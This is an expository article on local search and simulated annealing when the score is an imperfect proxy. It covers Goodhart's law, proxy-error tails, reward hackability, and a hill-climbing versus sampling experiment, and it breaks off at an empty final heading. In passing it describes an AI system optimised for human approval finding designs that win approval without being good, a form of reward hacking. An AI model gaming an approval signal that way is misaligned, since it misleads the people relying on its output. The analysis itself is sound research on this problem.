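# Local search and simulated annealing on imperfect proxy objectives

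## Proxy objectives and the two search methods

Local search is a family of optimisation methods that start from one complete candidate solution, such as a delivery timetable or a layout of components on a chip, make a small change to it, and use a numerical score to decide whether to keep the change. They repeat this, often many thousands of times. Engineers use them when there are far too many possible solutions to go through systematically. However, these methods may miss a solution that exists and can never prove that there isn't one, as *Local Search*, a section of artint.info's AI textbook, explains.

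Two versions matter here. Hill climbing keeps a change only if it raises the score. Simulated annealing sometimes keeps a change that lowers it.

Local search and simulated annealing both depend entirely on the score, which often only approximates what the person running the search wants. A search can therefore work as designed and still return something useless or harmful. This happens partly because of the score and partly because of how the search works.

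### The goal and the score

The *true goal*, V, is the value of a solution to the person who wants it. The *proxy objective*, U, is the score that the search maximises in place of V. The *proxy error* at a given solution is U − V. Most proxies have some error nearly everywhere, and small errors do little harm. An *exploit* is a solution with a high U and a low V. Exploits do not require intent, since a program that only swaps pairs of components can reach one.

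Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of exams. A student's knowledge of a subject normally goes along with the ability to pass exams in it, but a student with a strong enough incentive may cheat, which raises the mark without adding knowledge. Suppose a fair judge could measure knowledge on the same scale as marks. A student whose knowledge is worth 70 points and who scores 74 has a proxy error of 4. Another student, whose knowledge is worth 20 points, copies a script that earns 95. The proxy error is then 75, and the copied script is an exploit. Marks may still be an excellent guide to knowledge across the class, but a school that gives its prize to the highest mark will give it to the student who copied.

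This is the familiar form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Karwowski and colleagues describe how optimising the proxy U harder usually also improves the true objective V at first, but makes it worse beyond some point. *Over-optimisation* is the stage of a search when U still rises while V falls.

Some problems have little or no proxy error. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities, and if the salesman cares only about length, the score is the goal. For chip design, *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (Kirkpatrick, 1984) describes a score for the placement of circuits that adds the length of wire needed to penalties for estimated circuit loading, heat build-up, timing and wiring congestion. This score is a proxy for what the customer wants, a chip that works, and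 it depends on several estimates and on weights that somebody had to choose. An error in any of these estimates or weights is a proxy error.

### Neighbourhoods, basins and barriers

The *neighbourhood* of a solution is the set of solutions reachable from it in a single move. The designer of the search chooses the moves. On a chip, one natural move is to exchange the positions of two circuits, so a placement of 100 circuits has 4,950 neighbours. Each exchange is a small change, but Kirkpatrick points out that a long enough series of them can turn any placement into any other.

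A *local optimum* is a solution with no neighbour of higher U, and the global optimum has the highest U of all. Whether a solution is a local optimum depends on the moves as well as on the score. For example, a rotation of three circuits may improve a placement that no exchange of two can. The textbook chapter *SLS Algorithms* (SLS stands for stochastic local search) explains that larger neighbourhoods leave fewer local optima but take more computation to score, because the number of neighbours grows exponentially with the number of elements a single move may change. In what the chapter calls an exact neighbourhood, every local optimum is also global, but for most problems such a neighbourhood is exponentially large.

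We can picture U as the height of a landscape in which neighbouring solutions lie side by side. The *basin* of a local optimum is the set of starting points from which hill climbing ends there. If the hill climbing involves random choices, the same starting point can lead to different summits on different runs, so the basins have no sharp edges. A *barrier* is the drop in U that a search must accept to leave one basin for another. For example, if a summit is at U = 8 and the best route to another hill dips to U = 5, the barrier is 3.

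These are all features of U's landscape. The true goal, V, has its own landscape over the same solutions. The two differ where the proxy error is large, so a solution at a peak in U may be at the bottom of a pit in V. Neither search method has access to V.

### Hill climbing

In its simplest form the algorithm has three steps.

1. Start from some solution x, often a random one.
2. Look among the neighbours of x for one with a higher U.
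3. If there is one, move to it and go back to step 2. If there is none, stop and return x.

The variants differ in step 2. *First-improvement* hill climbing takes the first better neighbour it comes across. *Steepest* hill climbing scores the whole neighbourhood and takes the best. First-improvement steps are cheaper and usually gain less, so a run needs more of them. With a fixed order of inspection, repeated runs from the same start end at the same summit; with a random order, as *SLS Algorithms* notes, they can end at many different ones. (Usage varies a little. The textbook procedure at artint.info moves to the best neighbour even when that neighbour is worse than the present solution, and so can shuttle for ever between two local optima. A hill climber in the sense used here stops.)

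Steepest climbing can be far slower than picking at random among the improving neighbours. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) covers a family of landscapes on 7n yes-or-no variables that have only one summit, so every climber eventually reaches it. Steepest climbing can take at least 2ⁿ steps to get there, which is over a thousand for 70 variables and over a million for 140. With random picking, the average number of steps grows only polynomially.

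Most landscapes have many summits, and a single climb ends at whichever one its starting point leads to. One remedy is *restarts*, which means climbing repeatedly from new random starting points and returning the solution with the highest U. This works well when the highest hill is broad and smooth, because a random start will eventually land on its slopes. If the hill is covered in small bumps, however, every climb stops at the nearest bump. artint.info suggests that taking a few random steps between climbs may work better in that case, since a small step is enough to get off a small bump.

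### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing can accept a move that lowers U. Its one extra setting, the *temperature* T, controls how readily it does so.

1. Start from some solution x at a high temperature.
2. Pick one neighbour y at random and compute dU = U(y) − U(x).
3. Move to y with probability min(1, exp(dU/T)). Otherwise stay at x.
4. Lower T a little according to a *cooling schedule*, and go back to step 2 until the time runs out or the score stops improving.

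Step 3 is the Metropolis rule. If y is at least as good as x, dU is zero or positive, the exponential is at least 1, and the annealer always moves. If y is worse, dU is negative, and the chance of moving is smaller the larger the drop and the lower the temperature. According to figures from artint.info, at a temperature of 10 the annealer accepts a drop of 1 in U about 90 per cent of the time and a drop of 3 about 75 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 1, it accepts the smaller drop 37 per cent of the time and the larger one 5 per cent. At 0.1, it accepts a drop of 1 about once in 20,000 attempts and a drop of 3 almost never.

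Only the ratio dU/T enters the rule, so a temperature means nothing until one knows the scale of the score. Doubling every score and doubling T leaves the search exactly as it was. It also makes no difference to the exponentials whether a descent comes in one step or several: four successive drops of 1 have a joint acceptance probability of exp(−1/T) multiplied by itself four times, which is exp(−4/T), the same as for a single drop of 4. (Several steps do give the annealer more chances to turn back on the way down.)

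At a very high temperature, the annealer accepts nearly every move and wanders at random. Near zero, it accepts only moves that don't lower U, so it behaves like a first-improvement hill climber that also accepts ties. Kirkpatrick therefore treats hill climbing as a special case of annealing. An annealer held at a constant temperature between these extremes eventually converges to the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a solution is proportional to exp(U/T).

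The cooling schedule takes a run from the first regime to the last. A common choice is to multiply T by a constant after every step. With a constant of 0.99, T falls from 10 to about 0.07 after 500 steps. Kirkpatrick's recipe first doubles the temperature repeatedly until the annealer accepts about 80 per cent of attempted moves. It then cools by a constant ratio, with extra time in the range where the score is improving fastest, because that is where the system begins to freeze. An annealer *freezes* when it becomes too cold to cross barriers in the time left.

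The algorithm can return either the solution it holds at the end or the solution with the highest U that it visited at any time. Kirkpatrick suggests keeping a record of the best few solutions for small, rough problems, where gradual cooling has trouble settling on a good one. This record can only help when U measures the goal perfectly, but when U is a proxy, the run may return an exploit that it visited for a single step.

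### Where the noise came from

The acceptance rule is thirty years older than its use in optimisation. Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues introduced it in *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines* (1953) to calculate average properties of a substance, such as its pressure, from the behaviour of its particles. Placing the particles at random and averaging was impractical for a dense substance, because nearly every random arrangement has so high an energy that it contributes almost nothing to the average. Instead, they moved one particle at a time. They kept any move that lowered the energy, and kept a move that raised it by dE with probability exp(−dE/kT), where T is the temperature and k is a physical constant that converts temperature into energy. They proved that, in the long run, this method produces each arrangement with the probability given by statistical physics.

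None of this was a search for the best arrangement. The published calculation, for 224 hard discs in a square, did not need the random draw to decide whether to accept a move. Two hard discs either overlap or do not, so the change in energy was always zero or infinite.

In *Perspective on "Equation of state calculations by fast computing machines"*, Jorgensen writes the rule as min(1, p_new/p_old), where each p is the weight of an arrangement at the given temperature, proportional to exp(−E/kT). Physicists minimise energy, so E corresponds to −U. With k absorbed into T, the ratio of the two weights becomes exp(dU/T), which gives the rule in step 3.

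Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, replaced the energy of a physical system with the cost function of a design problem, which they described as a quantitative measure of the "goodness" of a complex system. They applied the method to partitioning, placing and wiring computer circuits, and to travelling salesman problems with up to several thousand cities. According to the encyclopedia article *Simulated annealing*, Vlado Černý described the same method independently in 1985. The name comes from metallurgy, where slow cooling lets a metal settle into a state of low energy.

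Simulated annealing adds noise to the search to get past local optima. Kirkpatrick said the inherent limitation of hill climbing is that it finds only local optima. He compared it to splat cooling, in which a cold surface draws heat out of molten metal so quickly that the atoms freeze into a glass with its defects locked in. In this analogy, restarting hill climbing is like splat cooling many samples and keeping the best one.

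He also measured the difference on the task of dividing the vertices of a random graph into two balanced groups with as few edges as possible between them. On graphs of 512 vertices, one annealing run took about as much computing time as 12 hill climbs. The best of 12 climbs should beat the average climb by about two standard deviations, but annealing beat the average climb by five on the denser graphs he tried and by ten on the sparsest. On graphs of 2,048 vertices, the margin grew to between 10 and 18 standard deviations, and an annealing run took as much computing time as 14 to 24 climbs.

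The gain from annealing depends on the problem. On eight travelling salesman problems of 400 cities each, annealing produced tours about 2 per cent shorter on average than an exhaustive hill climb with more elaborate moves. Kirkpatrick conceded that the simplest algorithms might be entirely adequate for randomly placed cities like these.

These experiments are good evidence that noise helps a search reach higher scores. But they measure cut edges and tour lengths, and in both tasks the score is the goal, so they cannot show what happens to V when the score and the goal differ.

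### A running example

A small made-up search space is enough to bring out the difficulty. It contains 10,101 solutions of three kinds.

| Kind of solution | Number | Proxy objective U | True goal V | Proxy error U − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 100 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Exploit | 1 | 10 | −10 | 20 |

The good solutions lie together in one region, and leaving it means accepting a drop of 4 in U. (The way out runs through a few connecting solutions at U = 4, too few to affect the counts, which the table leaves out.)

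By most standards this is a very good proxy. It scores 10,100 solutions correctly and one incorrectly, so an engineer who checked it against the true goal on a random sample of 100 solutions would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding the error. The error is also fixed. Scoring the exploit again gives 10 every time, so repeated measurement cannot expose it. The randomness in annealing affects which moves are proposed and accepted but does not change the score.

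The exploit is the global optimum of U, so a search that finds it has succeeded completely by the standard of Kirkpatrick's experiments. But its user receives a solution worth −10, which is worse than any ordinary solution. A hill climber that stops among the good solutions scores 2 points below the optimum, but gives its user a solution worth 8. Annealing was invented to overcome the kind of barrier that keeps the hill climber there.

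The noise is meant to help the search find the proxy's highest point, which may be the exploit. Does the noise make this kind of failure more or less likely?

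## The size, tails and shape of the proxy's error

Suppose for now that the search is perfect and always returns the solution with the highest U. The user's loss then depends only on the proxy error. Call this error X, so that U = V + X, and let a be the solution with the highest V and b the solution with the highest U. Since U(b) is at least as high as U(a),

V(a) − V(b) ≤ X(b) − X(a).

The left-hand side is what the user loses by getting b instead of a. This loss can't exceed the difference between the errors at those two solutions, so an error that is the same everywhere does no harm, however large it is. If the error never exceeds 5 points in either direction, the loss is at most 10. In the running example, the error is 20 at the exploit and 0 at the good solutions, which allows a loss of up to 20. The actual loss is 18, the drop from V = 8 to V = −10.

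This limit depends on the error at the very top of the ranking, where engineers have usually checked few solutions or none. The average error is no guide to it. In the example, the average error over the 10,101 solutions is about 0.002, and the correlation between U and V is 0.97. To make up for the missing checks, much of the theory assumes a distribution for the errors and works out what happens to V as one selects for higher and higher U.

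### Normally distributed errors

We assume that, for a randomly drawn solution, V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. We want the average V of the solutions that score u, written E[V | U = u].

Subtract a fraction k of the score from V, and choose k so that the remainder, V − kU, has no correlation with U. Because X is independent of V, the covariance of V with U is var(V), and the variance of U is var(V) + var(X). The covariance of V − kU with U is therefore var(V) − k(var(V) + var(X)), which is zero when k = var(V)/(var(V) + var(X)). For jointly normal variables, zero correlation means independence, so V − kU averages zero whatever the score. This gives

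E[V | U = u] = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

If var(V) is 4 and var(X) is 1, solutions that score 10 have an average V of 8. If var(X) rises to 16, the average is only 2. Most of a high score is then error, but a higher score still means a higher expected V. V also stays near its expected value. When var(X) is 1, V has a standard deviation of about 0.9 around its mean of 8, so a solution with U = 10 and V = −10, like the exploit in the running example, would be 20 standard deviations below the mean.

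Writers on Goodhart's law call this shrinkage the *regressional* form of the law. Decision analysts call a closely related effect the *optimizer's curse*. Selecting for a high score also selects for a high error, so the winning option's score overstates its value on average, even if the errors average zero over all the options. If 100 solutions are all worth 0 and their errors have a standard deviation of 1, the best score will be about 2.5 on average. The user will be disappointed, but the chosen solution is no worse than the other 99.

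### Heavy tails

Normal errors are this harmless because very large ones are rare. If V and X are both standard normal, a score of 10 could come from V and X both being 5, or from an error of 10 alone. The chance that both variables exceed 5 is about ten billion times the chance that X exceeds 10, so V nearly always contributes a substantial part of the highest scores.

Now suppose that each variable exceeds x with probability 1/x³. X alone exceeds 10 once in 1,000 draws, while both variables exceed 5 only once in about 15,600. A very high score now usually comes from one large variable, which is the error if large errors are more common than large values.

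A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Assuming that V and X are independent, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* what happens to V among solutions with U above a threshold t, as t rises.

- **Heavy-tailed error.** E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V], the plain average over all solutions. This requires V to have a finite mean and X to be *subexponential*, which means that the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely as one error to exceed a very high threshold. The tail of V must also be sufficiently lighter: for some p > 1, the ratio t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) must go to zero.
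- **Light-tailed error.** E[V | U > t] grows without limit. This requires P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) to go to zero, which holds for normal errors, and V to have a finite mean and no upper bound.

Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", which is a strong name for ending up with an average solution. With independent errors, the expected V can't go below that average. A solution with a higher V needs a smaller error to clear the threshold, so selection never favours a low V. (They find the same split between heavy and light tails when a KL penalty limits how far the search may move from its starting distribution.)

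V can still rise a long way before it falls back. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, track this change by calculating the correlation between U and V among the top-scoring fraction of solutions. They call Goodhart's law weak if further selection is useless and strong if it is harmful.

| True goal V | Proxy error X | Expected V as selection tightens |
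|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Rises for a long time before selection turns harmful |

Power-law errors cause harm because they overshoot. If the density of the error falls as x^(−β), an error that is at least x exceeds x by x/(β − 2) on average. With β = 3.5 and a score threshold of 3, a solution worth 1 needs an error of at least 2 to pass. Such errors average 3.33, which gives an average score of 4.33. A solution worth 0 needs an error of at least 3, and such errors average 5, so the worse solution scores higher on average when both pass.

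The harm can start early. When V is bounded and the errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that it starts roughly where the fraction selected equals the standard deviation of X divided by that of V. If the correlation between U and V is 0.99, avoiding the harm means selecting at least the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. But these figures depend on V being bounded. In a calculation where V also followed a power law and the ratio was 1/256, the harm began only when the selected fraction fell to about one in four million.

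### Errors that depend on the value

All these results assume that V and X are independent, and Kwa and colleagues concede that this seems to be false in practice. It is also false in the running example, where the only solution with an error is the worst one. The correlation is 0.97 over the whole space but −1 among the top 101 solutions. Selecting for U ≥ 10 gives an expected V of −10, far below the average of 0.08. If the errors were independent of V, this selection could not lower the expected V below the average.

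El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the floor can disappear when the error depends on V. In their example, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of V, but have thicker tails where V is lower. As selection tightens, the expected V goes to minus infinity.

Making a proxy more accurate can lower the true value of its top-scoring solutions. Suppose the true value V is standard normal and the error X is normal with a standard deviation of 2, so that solutions scoring 10 have an average V of 2. If the error is then removed from every solution with V below −1 or above 1, a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to a mediocre solution with a large error. The average V at that score drops to about 0.6, and it can't pass 1 at higher scores. Before the change, some of the best solutions also had large positive errors, which kept them at the top of the ranking.

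These failures are examples of the *extremal* form of Goodhart's law, in which a relation between U and V that holds among ordinary solutions breaks down at extreme scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a small example, a recommender system with one adjustable parameter whose designers underestimate how strongly past content shifts a user's tastes. Across 100,000 random values of the parameter, the correlation between estimated and actual satisfaction was 0.8. The best value gave an actual satisfaction of 56,539, but the value with the highest estimate gave only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, and the example is too limited to provide it because it has only one parameter and a hand-picked mistake.

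Few studies have measured the tails directly. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are trained on human judgements to score a language model's text. On 16,000 texts from a chat model, the larger reward model's scores looked roughly normal, but its scores on random strings were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring strings. The best they found scored 2.24, against about 0.33 for ordinary output. These results suggest light-tailed errors, but only indirectly, because they describe the distribution of U and not of X. The theorems also concern limits, whereas a finite search space always has a largest error. The outcome of a particular search therefore depends on whether some error is large enough to raise a solution's score above that of the best accurately scored solution.

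Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue from the theorems that real gaps between a proxy and a goal are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for good outcomes, and that without a mathematical description of the gap, nobody can tell whether it is harmless or will cause a collapse under strong optimisation. This is a good reason not to rely on the light-tail theorem, but a weaker reason to predict that V will fall. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so V may hold up in many cases that don't meet them.

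### Many near-ties

Small errors can also change which solution scores best, if enough candidates are close to the best score. The clearest analysis comes from physics and concerns the *Ising machine*, a special-purpose device that holds many spins, each set to +1 or −1, and searches for the arrangement with the lowest energy. The energy is a sum of terms, one for each coupled pair of spins and one for each individual spin, and the user encodes a problem in the coefficients of these terms. The device sets the coefficients with analogue controls, so each is slightly wrong. The intended energy is −V, the energy with the wrong coefficients is −U, and the error is fixed for any one set of coefficients.

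Albash, Martin-Mayor and Hen (2018), in *Analog Errors in Ising Machines*, assumed that the machine was otherwise perfect and asked how often its answer would still be the intended one. Compare the true optimum with a single rival that is worse by some gap in V. A term that has the same sign in both solutions adds the same error to each, and these errors cancel. Let W be the number of coupled pairs whose terms differ in sign between the two solutions, and D the number of single spins that differ. Each of these W + D terms counts positively for one solution and negatively for the other, so its coefficient error enters the comparison twice. If the coefficient errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the comparison has an error with standard deviation 2σ√(W + D). The rival overtakes the optimum with probability Φ(−z), where

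z = gap / (2σ√(W + D))

and Φ(−z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −z.

With a gap of 2, σ = 0.05 and W + D = 100, z is 2, and the rival scores higher than the true optimum about 2.3 per cent of the time. If there are 100 such rivals with independent errors, the probability that the true optimum outscores them all is 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. With 1,000 rivals, the probability is practically zero. Halving σ raises z to 4, and the optimum then outscores all 100 rivals 99.7 per cent of the time.

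Albash and colleagues expect the number of near-optimal rivals to grow at least polynomially with problem size, so for any fixed σ the optimum's chance of survival falls exponentially. They tested this in simulations on grids from 8 × 8 to 14 × 14 cells, with eight spins per cell. At each size they made 1,000 noisy versions of each of 100 problems with known solutions. Before counting a rival, they ran a simple descent on the intended energy to exclude differences that a few local moves would repair.

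The survival rate fell roughly as the theory predicts. To hold it constant on these grids, σ had to shrink as n^(−4/7), where n is the number of spins. On problems with three-way couplings the exponent was −2/3, and in the theoretical worst case it is −1. If the problem becomes ten times as large, the permissible error falls to about 27, 22 and 10 per cent of its former level, respectively.

At σ = 0.15, the new winners' average loss in V grew in proportion to the number of spins, at about 0.034 per spin, which is roughly equivalent to getting one of the weakest couplings wrong for every 20 spins. The new winners were often very different from the intended answer, but they were nowhere near as bad as the exploit in the running example. Near-ties make the true optimum hard to find, but they do much less to explain how a search could return something terrible.

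Albash and colleagues also ran one problem, with 1,142 spins, on a D-Wave 2000Q, a commercial quantum annealer. Quantum annealing uses quantum fluctuations to cross barriers, whereas simulated annealing uses temperature. The device rarely found the optimum even without added noise, and its answers moved further from the optimum as the noise increased. This fits the theory but is weak evidence, because thermal errors also contributed and the test covered only one problem.

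*Analog Errors in Quantum Annealing* (Pearson, Mishra and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger experiment on two generations of D-Wave device. It compared two ways of using the same number of physical spins at a coefficient noise of 0.07. Running four separate copies of each problem and keeping the best answer found the optimum for 11 of 100 large problems. Tying three copies together, with an extra spin to penalise disagreement and a majority vote at the end, found the optimum for 98 of them. Part of the gain comes from averaging, since the intended coefficients add up across the copies while independent errors partly cancel. Averaging can't remove an error that every copy shares, such as a badly chosen weight. Even for independent errors, Albash and colleagues calculate that the number of copies must grow with the problem size n, as n² in the worst case.

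All this holds only if the problem has many near-optimal solutions that are very different from the optimum. A simple chain of spins, each coupled to the next, doesn't have them. An error in some coefficient still changes the optimum of a long enough chain, but only locally, and a few moves would correct it. Spin glasses, in which couplings conflict, do have such solutions. Albash and colleagues regard spin glasses as the archetype of hard optimisation problems and expect the same fragility in any problem hard enough to justify a special machine. They support this with simulations of a few problem classes but have no general proof. If they are right, the problems for which people most want annealing are also those in which small errors most easily change which solution is best.

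### Features missing from the proxy

Unlike the errors in an Ising machine, an error from a missing feature has a preferred direction, because a search can raise U by using up whatever the proxy leaves out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes that a person values, only some of which the proxy covers. The true objective V rises with every attribute, and the proxy U rises with every attribute it covers. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. They prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest level. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. This would raise U, so the state would not be final.

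Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. V is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy, U, is the sum of revenue and engagement only. Suppose the system starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 units each of diversity and well-being, no attribute can fall below zero, and the optimiser treats the two attributes in each pair alike. V starts at 16 and U at 4. At first there are spare resources, and both rise. V peaks at 20, when all four attributes are at 5 and U is 10. Over-optimisation begins there, and U goes on rising to 14.1 while V falls to 14.1, below its starting point, because diversity and well-being have gone to zero.

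The result depends on the assumption that, once resources are at their limit, more of one attribute always means less of another. Some changes to a real design don't involve this trade-off. Shorter wires on a chip may also reduce delay, so a search that scores only wire length will improve both until it runs out of such changes, after which the two goals conflict.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which V ends up as low as one likes. For every level of V, the set of feasible states that reach that level must be closed and bounded, and the attributes missing from the proxy must have a low enough minimum. Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is too weak, because real minimums may not be that low. In his example, V = x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither can be negative and 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. Maximising x leads to V ≈ 4.25, which is a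 loss from a start at (3, 3) and a small gain from a start at (2, 2). He also objects that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every V with a lower limit, although proxies can also fail when V has one.

Neth's replacement compares the outcome with the starting point. Suppose a feature missing from the proxy starts above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. Then maximising the proxy eventually leaves the user worse off than doing nothing. This condition is easier to check against a real case, because we only need to judge whether losing that feature entirely would outweigh any gains elsewhere.

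Leaving something out does not always matter, however. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy *hackable* if U and V rank at least one pair of options in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. A tie in one of them doesn't count. They imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, since cleaning the attic scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. A proxy that weights all three rooms equally is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because it then ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, above cleaning only the kitchen.

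Skalse and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, any finite set of options has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor identical to V in its ranking. Layouts and tours form finite sets, so the result covers them, though someone still has to find the proxy. The result no longer holds once the options include all possible randomised policies. Suppose three solutions have V = 0, 4 and 10 and U = 0, 6 and 10. U ranks them correctly. But an even chance of the worst or the best has an expected V of 5, higher than the middle solution's 4, and an expected U of 5, lower than the middle solution's 6, so U ranks these two options in the wrong order. This matters for annealing because an annealer's output is random, and comparing two temperatures means comparing two probability distributions over solutions.

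Hackability is a very strict standard, because a single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference and whether or not any search would find the pair. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later work should weight disagreements by how likely they are to come up during optimisation. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built faulty proxies for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

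### Spikes, tilts and wrong slopes

Errors of the same size can do very different damage, depending on how they are spread over the search space.

The exploit in the running example is an isolated *spike* of 20 points. A random check will probably miss it, and the scores of nearby solutions don't reveal it. A perfect search always finds the spike, but an imperfect one may never come near it.

A *tilt* is an error that grows steadily in one direction. Suppose solutions are numbered from x = 0 to x = 100 and V = 10 − (x − 50)²/100, so the best solution is x = 50, where V is 10. Add an error of 0.2x. The largest error is again 20, but the highest U is at x = 60, where V is 9, so the user loses only 1 point. Almost any check of a few solutions would reveal the tilt. But every search that follows U will drift the same way, so a search can't avoid the tilt by luck. Doubling the tilt moves the highest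 U to x = 70 and quadruples the loss to 4 points. A tilt is also more harmful when V has a flatter peak, because V then falls more slowly away from the peak and the search drifts further.

Small systematic errors can be much worse when they accumulate over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a goal through an intermediate state that has no value in itself. The goal pays a reward of M, but after reaching it the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the proxy also pays M/20 for each step in the intermediate state. If the agent can reach the goal less than once in 20 steps, it earns more proxy reward by staying in the intermediate state for ever, and its true reward is then zero.

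A proxy can also have nearly correct values but wrong slopes. In another row, from x = 0 to x = 100, V = 0.1x and U equals V plus an error of 0.2 at every even-numbered solution. No score is off by more than 0.2, and U is highest at x = 100, which is also the best solution, so a perfect search loses nothing. But from any even-numbered solution before the end, a step forward raises V by 0.1 and lowers U by 0.1. A hill climber that starts at x = 20 and moves one place at a time therefore stays there, with V = 2, although the best solution has V = 10. For local search, a proxy needs accurate differences between neighbours as well as accurate values, and the next section describes an experiment on fitting slopes directly. This row has a series of barriers 0.1 high but no exploit, and an annealer at a temperature of 0.1 would accept such a drop 37 per cent of the time.

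## Hill climbing compared with random sampling

Two search methods can run into different errors on the same proxy. The simplest method to compare with hill climbing is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n solutions at random and keeps the one with the highest U. The theorems on heavy and light tails apply to randomly drawn solutions, but a hill climber reaches a high score by starting from a lower-scoring solution and improving it. The solutions where it stops may therefore differ from randomly drawn solutions with the same score.

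In February 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of AI alignment, asked whether a solution found by local search is worse than one found by sampling when both have the same proxy score. He had usually treated all optimisation as sampling, with n bits of optimisation meaning the best of 2ⁿ random draws, so 10 bits meant the best of 1,024. He suspected that this model described most real searches poorly and wanted to know how they differed from it.

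### The rocket and the five steps

In Garrabrant's example, an engineer uses an advanced AI system to design a rocket. She could have the system optimise for written specifications, then look through its designs until she finds one she approves of. Or she could build an accurate model of a human, have the system optimise for both the specifications and the model's approval, and then look through the designs in the same way.

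Either way she ends up with a design that a person has approved. Garrabrant worried more about the design optimised for approval. When the system works only from the specifications, human approval is a test for which nobody has prepared the design. When the system also optimises for approval, it may find designs that win approval without being any good. He thought approval might be a good guide to value among sampled designs, even a great many of them, and a bad guide among designs that local search had pushed towards approval. He granted that he might be underestimating how many designs the engineer would have to go through before she approved one, since all that sampling is selection too. (One reader doubted that she would sample for long. After a few bad designs, she would go back and correct the specifications.)

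To get at the general question, he proposed an experiment in five steps.

1. Choose a true function V, for example a randomly initialised neural network.
2. Choose a proxy U, either by adding a random error to V or by training another network to imitate V.
3. Fix a distribution from which to draw random points.
4. Define a distribution of climbed points: draw a point in the same way, then improve it locally on U. This could mean k small steps uphill, or drawing k more points close by and keeping the best.
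5. From each distribution, keep only the points whose U lies in one narrow, high band, and compare their average V.

Step 5 removes a stronger search's advantage in reaching high scores, leaving only the quality of solutions at a given score to compare. Garrabrant expected the answer to depend heavily on the choices made in the earlier steps.

When every climb runs to a summit, hill climbing gives a lower average V than random sampling at the same score if exploits have larger basins than sound solutions with that score. Suppose ten solutions score exactly 10. Nine of them have a V of 10, and one is an exploit with a V of −10. Random draws that reach this score are equally likely to hit any of the ten, so their average V is 8. A hill climber reaches each solution in proportion to the size of its basin, which is the set of starting points that lead to it. If the exploit's basin is as large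 as the other nine together, the climbs that reach a score of 10 have an average V of 0. If only one in a hundred of those climbs ends at the exploit, the average is 9.8.

### The Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen experiment

Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen ran a version of the experiment at a workshop that Garrabrant also attended. Their true function was a neural network with three hidden layers of ten units each. It took ten inputs and gave one output, all between 0 and 1. Networks with random weights were so smooth and so similar to one another that a proxy learned them too easily. The two researchers therefore trained each true network for 5,000 steps on 1,023 points of random data, which made it more irregular.

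The proxy was a network of the same shape, trained for 1,000 steps to match the true function's values at 50 random points. They drew a million random points, sorted them into narrow bands by proxy score, and averaged the true value in each band. They then moved the same points 50 steps uphill on the proxy, each step following the gradient (the direction in which the score rises fastest), and sorted them again. They did all this ten times and averaged the results.

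At equal proxy score, the points found by hill climbing had lower true values than the random ones fairly consistently across the range, as Garrabrant had feared. But the hill-climbing points did better than the random ones when the proxy was trained to match the true function's gradients at the sampled points instead of its values.

They checked the method in two ways. Wide proxy-score bands could make the comparison misleading, because climbed points might cluster near the top of a band and random points near the bottom. At the width they used, the two groups' average proxy scores differed by at most 0.01 within a band. They also replaced hill climbing with best-of-100 sampling. A best-of-100 point is no different from any other random point with the same proxy score, so the two groups should have had equal true values, and they did.

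Ten pairs of small networks can't settle how local search behaves in general. The proxy had very little training data, only 50 points for a ten-dimensional cube with 1,024 corners. Matching gradients also supplies more information than matching values, because each point then gives ten numbers instead of one. More information would improve any proxy, but it doesn't by itself explain why climbed points should overtake random points scored by the same proxy. The experiment does show that changing the proxy can reverse the sign of the effect, even when the search stays the same.

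### Why slopes matter

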